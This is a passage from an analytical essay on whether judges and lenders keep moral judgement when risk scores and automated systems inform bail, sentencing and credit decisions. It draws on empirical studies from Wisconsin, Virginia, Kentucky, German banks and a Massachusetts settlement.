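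Solove and Matsumi reach a similar conclusion about decisions in civilian life. Courts can use software to try to predict recidivism, but the software can't determine whether or how much recidivism should count towards a sentence. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, while the right length of her sentence depends on what punishment is for. They also use the example of university admissions, where good admissions officers want both to be consistent and to make exceptions for unusual applicants, and nobody has a rule for when to do which.

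Wood and Rebera suggest that developers would probably have codified these human capacities already if they could. That inference is weak, since companies leave out many things that would be possible but expensive. Machine learning also doesn't need codified rules, and software that could learn an underwriter's judgement from her overrides might learn to imitate a wise judge in the same way. The imitation would be least trustworthy in unprecedented cases, which is where Wood and Rebera's argument is most convincing. The software's owner would also struggle to give a defendant any reason to accept the result other than its resemblance to what the judge would have done.

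Another worry is that unwritten judgement is hard to check. Two defendants with the same record may get different sentences because one judge saw something the other did not, or because one was in a bad mood. Solove and Matsumi accept that inconsistency can be a problem but also see virtues in it. A biased judge affects the people in her own courtroom, whereas biased software can affect everyone it scores, and differences between judges may reflect real disagreement in society. This argument has some merit, though it is unlikely to reassure a defendant assigned to the harsher judge.

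Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't fully separate AI from moral judgement. It is a reason to leave individual cases to a person, but the score that person receives still depends on somebody's decision to predict rearrest, to use age, and to call a 35 per cent risk "high". Solove and Matsumi write that machines "hide the human element but do not eliminate it". On their account, people make moral judgements both before and after the score is produced.

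The account of wisdom that Wood and Rebera rely on also fits badly with the idea that software can make the prediction and leave a person to weigh it. Suppose a defendant missed two hearings because her child was in hospital. The database records two failures to appear, and the software raises her risk score. A judge who hears the reason stops regarding the absences as the kind of event the court was worried about. That changes both how likely the judge thinks another absence is and how much it would matter, so she is not just weighing the software's prediction.

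## Do judges keep the moral choice when they are given a risk score?

A judge who hears a good reason for a defendant's missed hearings is free to disregard them, even if they raised the risk score. Researchers have studied how often judges in several American courts use this freedom, and for what purposes. Their use of it depends largely on how they receive the score and what the law allows them to consider.

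### How a score enters a case

A bail hearing takes place soon after arrest and often lasts only minutes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs this choice. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal record to compute separate scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond. Someone has therefore decided, before the judge sees the case, how much misbehaviour the county should accept.

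At sentencing, judges usually receive the risk score with other paperwork. Wisconsin judges have received COMPAS scores as bar charts in the presentence report, which describes the offender's background. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a simpler presentation in Virginia. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets, and the cover page shows the range of sentences that the state's guidelines recommend. If a nonviolent offender's score is below the cut-off, they also tick a box beneath the range labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges can find the score further inside, but it only ranks offenders and doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

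Judges also have different aims at bail and at sentencing. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) summarises the legal aim of bail as setting the lowest bail that will get the defendant to court and keep the public safe. Risk is therefore most of what a bail judge may consider, although she still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits alone, according to an estimate cited in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang). The same paper contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges also balance retribution against mercy. Sentencing judges may consider deterrence too, so even a perfect forecast of an offender's behaviour would leave most of the moral question open.

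### What the Loomis ruling allows

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the formula because its maker kept it secret, that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

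The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or how closely to supervise someone on probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as too risky, which is what the dispute over its fairness is about.

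The ruling depends on the claim that a human decides. It assumes that a judge can see a bar marked "high", set it aside when choosing the length of the sentence, and explain the sentence on other grounds. A careful judge may be able to do this, but requiring her to give independent reasons can't show whether the score influenced her, because most serious cases offer enough other reasons to support a range of sentences. It is also hard to separate diverting low-risk offenders from deciding whom to imprison. If a judge diverts one of two similar offenders because of a low score, the other goes to prison partly because of a higher score.

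The warnings are useful only to judges who know the risk tools. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in Virginia in which 29 per cent of judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used, and 22 per cent were slightly familiar or unfamiliar with it. Virginia's formula is public, so secrecy does not explain the unfamiliarity. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that courts have placed little restriction on risk tools. Their *Online Appendix* (2023), which includes a list covering more than half of the American states, notes that in 2019 Iowa's Supreme Court also let sentencing judges consider the tools.

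### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

To measure how a risk score changes judges' decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial in Dane County that gave the judge the PSA in some hearings and withheld it in others. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it. The table uses their interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
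|---|---|---|
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail imposed, all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The judge in this trial agreed with the PSA's recommendations in 75.5 per cent of cases when she saw them and 69.9 per cent when she did not. The PSA's influence is the difference, about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, or roughly one case in eighteen. An administrator who knew only the 75.5 per cent could easily conclude that the software was deciding most of the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in *Man and machine* that judges in this trial followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time,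 but that is how often the judge agreed with recommendations she had not seen.

Seeing the PSA's recommendation led the judge to demand cash bail more often from defendants for whom the PSA recommended it and less often from everyone else. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the judge required cash bail from about a quarter of defendants with or without the PSA.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers cannot assume that the defendant would have acted like other people with the same record, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the record omits.

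Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose W people in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows W, but it should be about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people and wrongly demands cash from the other W − 600. With the PSA, she gives signature bonds to 620 of them and wrongly demands cash from W − 620. The PSA has prevented 20 wrongful demands, whatever W is. The method works only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so defendants should not know whether she saw it.

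In the real trial, the judge's overall error rate did not change when she saw the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the court had followed the PSA in every case, it would have made more errors than the judge did about missed hearings and violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved.

That comparison counts both kinds of error equally, which is itself a moral judgement. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed earlier data from the same trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes harmful enough. A county more concerned about crime than wrongful detention could therefore prefer the PSA to the judge, even though the judge made fewer mistakes. In the early data, the PSA also seemed to make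 the judge more lenient to women and stricter with risky men, though the review reports no change in errors for either sex or across races. In *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers used a trial in Utah to assess and revise the PSA.

### When is an override a mistake?

A judge who departs from a recommendation may be exercising moral judgement, or she may be forecasting badly. Economists have tried to measure the forecasting errors. In the most influential study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained software to predict which defendants in New York City would misbehave before trial, and compared its bail choices with those of real judges. *Man and machine* describes their work in detail.

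Kleinberg and colleagues also faced the selective labels problem and had no experiment to help, but the courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, and researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They can have the software choose the 10 riskiest of those 90 to jail, then compare the other 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the software's 80 committed fewer crimes, the software chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. This comparison can't show how the 10 people jailed by the lenient judge would have behaved, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

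"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that following the software could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. When strict judges jailed more people, they picked the additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also put a lot of weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous.

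A critic can object that researchers see a judge's decision but not her forecast. If she jails a man with a 30 per cent risk and releases a woman with a 40 per cent risk, she may have forecast badly, or she may have released the woman because the woman looks after three children. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the judge cares about something that the researchers left out. In the terms of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, the researchers may have mistaken a difference in payoffs for an error in prediction.

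Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly to reduce this problem, since the law allowed judges to consider only the defendant's risk before trial. They also checked that concern about defendants' jobs and marriages did not explain their results. Still, a judge could think it disproportionate to hold a defendant for weeks over a minor charge, however likely the defendant is to miss court. Even if the law forbids that reasoning, it is a moral judgement rather than a forecasting error. Moral judgement is a less convincing explanation for their finding that software trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did. Such software learns what judges usually do and leaves out how they vary from one case to the next, so some of that variation was probably inconsistency.

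*Man and machine* also describes a reanalysis of the same data by Rambachan (2024), who made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with software where they made these mistakes improved outcomes, but whether to replace them in every case depended on what one wanted the bail system to do.

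Some judges improve on the software's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in one American city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

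According to *Man and machine*, the judges who did well were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did badly were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little despite seeming relevant to whether someone would miss court. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is small. A judge can also fail this test by pursuing an aim other than preventing misconduct, but other aims have little legal standing at bail, and it is hard to justify jailing somebody because of an address that does not make her riskier. If a court kept every override in order to preserve moral judgement, it would also keep a lot of bad forecasting.

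### What Virginia's legislature decided and what its judges decided

Virginia is the clearest case of lawmakers making one moral choice and judges another. In 1994 the state abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and required offenders to serve at least 85 per cent of their terms. To free the prison beds that these changes would require, it set a goal of diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The state's sentencing commission then used the records of 1,500 offenders to build a risk score that predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. From July 2002 the score applied statewide to many people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud.

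The commission set the cut-off so that the 25 per cent with the lowest scores would qualify for diversion. It based this on the number of offenders the state wanted to keep out of prison, rather than on weighing the harm of a new crime against the harm of imprisonment, as a bank might weigh a default against a lost customer. If the state had needed to free more prison beds, more people would have counted as low risk, even if their behaviour had been the same.

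The legislature also chose to spare the offenders least likely to offend again, when it could have spared the poorest, those with young children, or those least to blame. That is a reasonable moral choice, and elected lawmakers have a much better claim to make it than a software vendor.

The choice gave young people higher risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only nine. On those two items alone, a 20-year-old who had never been locked up scored four points higher than a 50-year-old who had been locked up five times as an adult. Among offenders with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older offenders to count as low risk.

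A young offender can be high in risk and low in blame for the same reasons. She is more impulsive than an older person and more easily led by her friends, which makes her more likely to commit another crime. But these traits also make it harder for her to resist committing the first one, which is one reason to blame her less for it. Stevenson and Doleac point out that every American state has separate courts for children, and that several have raised or considered raising the age at which adult courts take over. They also note that many young offenders grow out of crime. Still, a victim of burglary may not care how old the burglar was, and someone who thinks that prison exists to prevent crime over the next few years will want to lock up a lot of young people.

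Virginia's judges tended to be more lenient with young offenders. Among offenders with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely to avoid prison and jail, whether or not the state recommended them for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the recommendations. Relative to older offenders, young offenders' incarceration rate would have risen by 15 percentage points and their sentences would have become about 50 per cent longer. The actual increases were four percentage points and about 12 per cent.

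Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges spared young people because they had better information about risk. They used machine learning to build a second risk score from more of the offender's record. This score did not help predict which offenders the judges would spare, so the judges do not seem to have been correcting the official score with other facts from the record. The judges were also more lenient to women and to unemployed people, which looks more like mercy than an attempt to predict risk. Stevenson and Doleac call these explanations exploratory, and their data did not include everything a judge could see, such as remorse.

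The same freedom produced differences that are much harder to defend. In the *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac compare offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, and adjust for a second risk score of their own that takes race into account. The estimates imply that young offenders received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than others, while Black offenders received sentences about 13 per cent longer than others. Differences in measured risk therefore do not explain the racial gap.

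Overall, the reform didn't do what the legislature wanted. Judges followed only 44 per cent of recommendations for diversion. The share of eligible offenders who went to prison or jail did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did. Sentences became shorter for people below the cut-off and longer for people above it. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for severity, although the state had intended recommendations only as a reason for leniency. The tool was also not especially good at predicting reoffending. Its AUC was 0.579, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, and a more complex model built from more data reached only 0.591.

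A better way to measure the cut-off's effect is to compare nearly identical offenders on either side of it. Those just above it were six percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. That is a large effect for a single ticked box, but much smaller than one would expect if judges had handed over the decision. The effect was largest in the first two years, and the estimates for most later years are consistent with no effect. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 per cent to 35–40 per cent. One judge, asked about the tool, compared using it to going to a psychic.

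The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. By using their own judgement, Virginia's judges protected many of the young, but they also locked up many older, low-risk people whom the legislature had wanted to spare. It would therefore be too generous to conclude that they replaced a crude policy with a wiser one.

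In many Virginia felony cases, the person who weighed the offender's youth against the risk score was probably a prosecutor rather than a judge. Juries decided about 2 per cent of the state's felony convictions, and judges sitting alone decided about 10 per cent. The rest came from guilty pleas, many of them with a sentence that the prosecution and defence had agreed on. The judge had to approve the agreement, but the prosecutor could see the risk score while negotiating it.

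### Does a recommendation give judges cover?

Judges have their own interests as well as moral views. Newspapers may blame a judge if she releases somebody who then commits a serious crime, but nobody will know if she jails somebody who would have behaved. A recommendation to release might reduce her share of the blame.

Albright tested this idea in Kentucky, where bail judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

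A simplified version of Albright's model shows why a recommendation could still affect judges' decisions. Let p be the chance of misconduct, C the penalty to the judge if it happens after a lenient decision, and D the weight she gives to avoiding detention. She will be lenient if pC < D. With C = 10 and D = 2, she is lenient when the risk is below 20 per cent. If she can put half the blame on the recommendation, C falls to 5 and she is lenient below 40 per cent. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk now avoids money bail, although neither the defendant's risk nor the judge's view of detention has changed.

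After the law took effect, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 per cent compared with those for high-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from another provision, which required judges to consider the risk levels that some of them had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased leniency by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could tell without software that these people were low risk.

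One weakness of the comparison is that the law may also have affected the high-risk defendants who served as the control group. If Kentucky's judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning, as Virginia's seem to have done, some of the measured gap came from harsher treatment of high-risk people. This might help explain why a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration rates. A defendant who avoids money bail may also stay in jail for other reasons, such as charges in another case.

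The evidence that judges used the recommendations as cover is indirect, because nobody observed their motives. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) refers to "reputational cover", while the 2025 version refers to reduced liability. Judges might instead have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature, or because following a recommendation takes less effort than deciding for themselves.

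Other findings make it more plausible that judges use risk scores as cover. Several judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after it was introduced, perhaps because judges could now point to a second opinion when they were lenient. Public pressure can also push judges towards severity. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

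The cover that a recommendation provides could leave a judge with more moral control or less. A judge who always thought that poor defendants should not sit in jail because they can't pay $500 can now act on that belief without risking her career. Another may have no view and follow the recommendation because it is safe, in which case the people who drafted the law made the choice for her. Both judges would produce the same increase in lenient decisions, so Albright's figures can't distinguish between them. The election study is less flattering to judges, since their moral views probably didn't change before the vote and then change back after it.

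Leniency may also benefit some defendants more than others. In Kentucky, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in release grew. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the growth largely to judges in some regions adopting the tool more than judges in others. Even so, a Black defendant who stays in jail because her county's judges ignore the recommendations has a complaint against those judges.

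### Modest effects and their limits

*Man and machine* concludes from this research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. The Dane County trial and the fading effect in Virginia both support this, and count against the most pessimistic version of the delegation claim, in which judges stop thinking for themselves once they see a score.

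Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that their search for studies was not exhaustive and that the good studies cover a few tools, nearly all in the United States. They mention an earlier analysis of 22 studies which found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration and less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They say the evidence can't show whether the effects are small because of the particular tools courts have used or would stay small with better ones.

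The conclusion that the effects are modest also depends on which studies one counts. The review does not cite Albright's work, and the 30 to 40 per cent increase in leniency that Albright found near a cut-off is not modest. The difference may be related to what judges received, because Kentucky's lawmakers attached an explicit recommendation to a score that judges already had, whereas the Wisconsin trial introduced the score and the recommendation together. If recommendations have effects of their own, a court that wants to leave the moral choice with the judge should worry more about the recommendation on the cover page than about the formula behind it.

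The finding about over-reliance is even less secure. Judges who often override a tool are not following it blindly, but they may be overriding it in the wrong cases. In Dane County, the PSA may have led judges to avoid some mistakes and make others. A better test would be whether judges follow a recommendation that researchers know is wrong, but researchers rarely have such cases from real courts.

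Generative AI raises the same questions, but there is less evidence about it. In a 2024 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial data to test a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it also classified defendants less accurately than she did. Newer models might forecast better, but a better forecast would not settle how much risk justifies jail.

At least one judge has consulted chatbots about a sentence, though not about risk. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and federal guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Judge Kevin Newsom asked several chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means and discussed their answers in a separate opinion. The people who wrote the guidelines had already decided that restraining a victim makes a robbery worse, but the court still had to decide whether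 the rule covered a cashier who stood still at gunpoint.

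## Who makes the moral choice when a loan is decided automatically?

A judge who is given a risk score still has to pass the sentence herself, but an online applicant for a small loan can get an answer before anyone at the bank has read her application. The delegation claim, that humans no longer make the moral choice once no person decides the individual case, is therefore more plausible in lending than in court. Testing it means finding out who made which decisions beforehand and what the remaining staff are allowed to change.

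### The path of a German loan

Banks publish little about how they divide this work. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for German consumer loans of up to about a million euros. The study draws on a roundtable with 13 experts, followed by interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, representatives of the financial regulator and staff of Schufa, the credit bureau that most German lenders use. The study maps who does what but does not count how often staff overrule the system, and bank employees have some reason to stress their own importance.

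When someone applies for a loan, the bank rates her using its own data, such as her income, spending and account history. Schufa supplies a score based on facts such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and loans she has, some of which it gets from other companies, including mobile phone providers. The bank's system combines the rating and the score and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system can't reach a clear recommendation, so a risk analyst reviews the file.

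The table is based on this account and adds exclusion rules, under which a lender refuses any applicant who lacks a certain attribute, before a model scores them. Earnest Operations, an American student lender, used such rules.

| Stage | What people chose in advance | Who chose it | What staff can change in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | Which debts and missed payments count | The bureau | Nothing |
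| Exclusion rules | Whom to refuse without a score | The lender's managers | Nothing, if the rule runs automatically |
| Lender's own rating | The rules and their weights | Managers, whose IT staff program them | The data they enter |
| Green or red light | Where the cut-offs lie | Managers | Exceptions for unusual cases |
| Yellow light | How wide the uncertain band is | Managers | The analyst decides afresh |

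People made a choice at every stage, which is a problem for the delegation claim. The German systems are especially hard to reconcile with it because, according to the interviewees, they use if-then rules that follow management's instructions, not machine learning. If the light turns red for an applicant with three current loans, that is because managers approved a rule that led to this result, and they could have approved a different one.

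To count fully against the delegation claim, the evidence should also show that these people understood what they were choosing, which is much less clear. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same project by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, reports that no individual or institution has a complete overview of the process. A bank's managers choose how much weight to give the Schufa score, but Schufa chooses what goes into it. If an applicant's score is lower because she has four credit cards, she may be unable to find anyone who decided that she should lose this loan for having them.

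There is also little sign that managers regard these as moral choices. Züger and colleagues describe a good credit decision, from the bank's point of view, as one that is at least profitable, has a low risk of default and complies with the law. They list influences on managers such as the European Central Bank's interest rates, discrimination law and a shortage of skilled staff. If interest rates rise and the bank tightens its cut-off, an applicant who would have been accepted in January can be refused in March with the same chance of repaying. The managers have accepted more wrongful refusals in exchange for fewer defaults. That may well be the right decision, but they would probably describe it as a response to the market.

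### What staff may change

Bank employees told Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions. A credit risk expert said that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating, or refuse one despite a good rating, if she has reasons. The employees' account seems accurate for yellow cases, where the analyst can consider additional criteria and is largely independent of the recommendation, but less accurate for the rest. According to HIIG, front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data are clear, and make decisions only in exceptional cases that need an individual solution.

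One adviser gave the example of a couple in which the husband had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another banker remembered parents on parental leave. He had not expected them to get a home loan until a colleague suggested processing the application by hand. HIIG cites people's ability to handle such special cases as a reason why human judgement is indispensable.

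In both stories, though, the employee corrected a forecast. The retiring husband was a good risk whom the form described badly. In the terms of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, the adviser changed the probability and left the payoffs alone. He didn't decide that the bank should count the couple's disappointment, or accept a higher risk of default because they deserved the house. An underwriter can do valuable work like this without making the moral choice that the human-decides claim assigns to her.

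Employees can also make forecasts worse. One business adviser complained about colleagues who reject a customer because the bank once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher recalled a bank representative saying that the bank will refuse a loan if an employee has a bad gut feeling about the applicant, even when everything looks good. The researcher thought this was more common with property loans than with consumer loans. A single default in an industry is weak evidence, and a gut feeling is hard to distinguish from prejudice.

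Access to exceptions is unequal. The retiring couple had an adviser who knew about the severance pay. A couple in the same position who applied online might have had nowhere to mention it, because online forms often have no free text field. Züger and colleagues point out that if banks remove more of their staff, applicants will have to describe themselves correctly to the system. This favours people who know which facts matter, and the interviewed bankers believed that most customers don't.

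Staff often don't know much about the system either. Some front-line employees called it AI, while their managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Mistaking it for AI could affect how staff use it. An adviser who thinks a red light reflects patterns in millions of past loans has a reason to defer to it. If she knew it reflected a rule about employment status that somebody wrote with ordinary employees in mind, she would be more willing to question it when a man living on severance pay applies.

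Incentives also affect an analyst's decisions. Züger and colleagues suggest that an employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts will be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on loan volume. Fear of punishment for a single bad decision may also make staff less willing to depart from the recommendation. If an analyst approves a yellow case that defaults, her name is on the file, but a borrower she wrongly refuses goes elsewhere and the bank has no record of the mistake. Kentucky's bail judges were in a similar position before the state gave them a recommendation to point to. A manager who designs the bonus scheme therefore affects how an analyst weighs these two errors, even if the analyst is formally free to decide either way.

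### Who gets a person's attention?

The width of the yellow band determines which applicants a human considers at all. Setting it looks like a staffing question, which a bank could settle by comparing the cost of a review with the gain from it. The calculation can be illustrated with the bank from the earlier loan example, which gains 100 on a repaid loan, loses 400 on a default and has a cut-off of 0.80.

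Suppose a review costs 15 and, for one applicant in four, reveals whether she would repay. Otherwise the analyst learns nothing and follows the cut-off. Without a review, the bank would refuse an applicant with a 0.78 chance of repaying, so a review helps the bank only if it reveals that she would repay. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.78 × 100 = 19.5, which is more than the review costs. The bank would approve an applicant with a 0.97 chance of repaying, so a review helps only if it reveals a future default. The expected benefit is then 0.25 × 0.03 × 400 = 3, which is less than the review costs, so the bank should approve her automatically.

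Now suppose the bank also counts a loss of 60 to each refused applicant who would have repaid. The cut-off falls to about 0.71, as before, but the value of a review also changes. Finding a good borrower among people below the cut-off is now worth 160, because it earns the bank 100 and spares the borrower a loss of 60.

| Chance of repaying | Value of a review to the bank alone | Result | Value if the applicant's loss counts | Result |
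|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | Refuse automatically | 16 | Refer |
| 0.55 | 13.75 | Refuse automatically | 22 | Refer |
| 0.78 | 19.5 | Refer | 22 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 3 | Approve automatically | 3 | Approve automatically |

A bank that considers only itself should refer applicants between 0.60 and 0.85 for review, while one that also counts the applicant's loss should refer everyone between 0.375 and 0.85. The upper limit is the same because a default costs the bank the same amount in both cases. The additional reviews all go to applicants between 0.375 and 0.60, whom the first bank refuses without review.

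These figures are invented, and a real bank would have to estimate how much its analysts discover. But they show that moral judgement enters an automated process before referral, when somebody decides whose mistaken refusal is worth paying an analyst to prevent. If the referral band starts at 0.60, an applicant at 0.55 never reaches an analyst who might show compassion.

### Can software copy a manager's adjustments?

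Evidence on how lenders use their discretion is easier to find in business lending. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms between 2010 and 2018 at a large American commercial bank whose managers could adjust each borrower's risk rating. A scorecard first rated a firm from 1, the safest, to 15, the riskiest. A manager then considered the firm's finances and less tangible matters, such as how its leaders had coped with earlier trouble, and set the final rating that the bank used in its decision.

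Managers often changed the ratings, mostly upwards, which made firms look riskier. The most common scorecard rating was 9. Managers left 7,671 of these ratings alone, raised 3,133 to 10 or 11, and lowered 1,304 to 7 or 8. Some changes were drastic, such as moving a firm from 7 to 13.

The bank's incentives may explain the direction. It judged the managers who set ratings by how much risk they took on, and a separate group of loan officers by how many deals they brought in. Harding and Vasconcelos regard this as a sensible way to avoid conflicts of interest, which it probably is, but it also gave the final say on risk to the people with more reason to worry about defaults than about turning away good customers. A manager who raises a rating from 9 to 10 may sincerely believe that the firm is riskier, but the bank's choice of what to reward has pushed the managers as a group toward caution.

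Harding and Vasconcelos then trained several kinds of software to predict the managers' final ratings. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched the manager's rating just under 96 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a simpler statistical model and about 24 per cent for always guessing the most common rating. The researchers conclude that the bank might process loans faster and more cheaply without managers, with very comparable results.

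This seems to support Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's expectation that software could learn people's judgement from their overrides. But the 96 per cent figure measures agreement with managers, not success in predicting default. The data included only 359 defaults, which Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately ignored, so nobody can tell from their study whether the managers' changes improved the ratings. The bank also rated some firms more than 50 times, which probably made it easier to predict a firm's next rating from its others.

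There may also have been little moral judgement for the software to copy. Adding qualitative and categorical information, including assessments of a firm's managers, to the scorecard rating and financial figures improved the software's accuracy by only 0.6 per cent. The bank's managers may have been responding mainly to the same financial facts as the scorecard, in a more complicated way. Harding and Vasconcelos mention that a bank might have social goals, such as helping minority-owned businesses, but leave these for later research. If a bank manager did give a struggling local firm the benefit of the doubt, her decision would appear in this study as a small prediction error.

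The managers' ratings became easier for software to reproduce over time. A model trained on each year's ratings matched 91.2 per cent of them in 2010 and 96.4 per cent in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, or managers may have come to rely on it more, and the data don't show which. If managers were deferring to the scorecard more, software trained on their recent decisions would partly be learning from the output of an earlier algorithm that managers had signed off.

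Not all lenders defer. Harding and Vasconcelos cite an experiment by Carter and Hersh with another large bank, in which most managers did not change their beliefs when they received an algorithm's predictions about loans. A study of overrides would also miss some discretion, because managers at the commercial bank could change the score itself by altering the balance-sheet figures before the scorecard ran, for example by substituting the bank's own valuation of a firm's property.

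### What Massachusetts alleged about Earnest

The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest Operations, which mainly makes and refinances private student loans, contains an unusually detailed account of who made which choices inside an automated lender. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them but agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, so no court has tested them.

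Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Graduates of colleges with high default rates got lower scores, and therefore worse interest rates or refusals. The state alleged that this was more likely to harm Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

A lender can argue that a college's default rate may help predict what its graduates will earn. But like a score based on postcodes, it marks down careful borrowers for what other people did, in this case their former classmates. The claim that the score is neutral is also weaker if the state's account is right. According to the state, people chose the variables and weights in Earnest's early model on the hypothesis that they would predict default, rather than deriving the weights from data on defaults.

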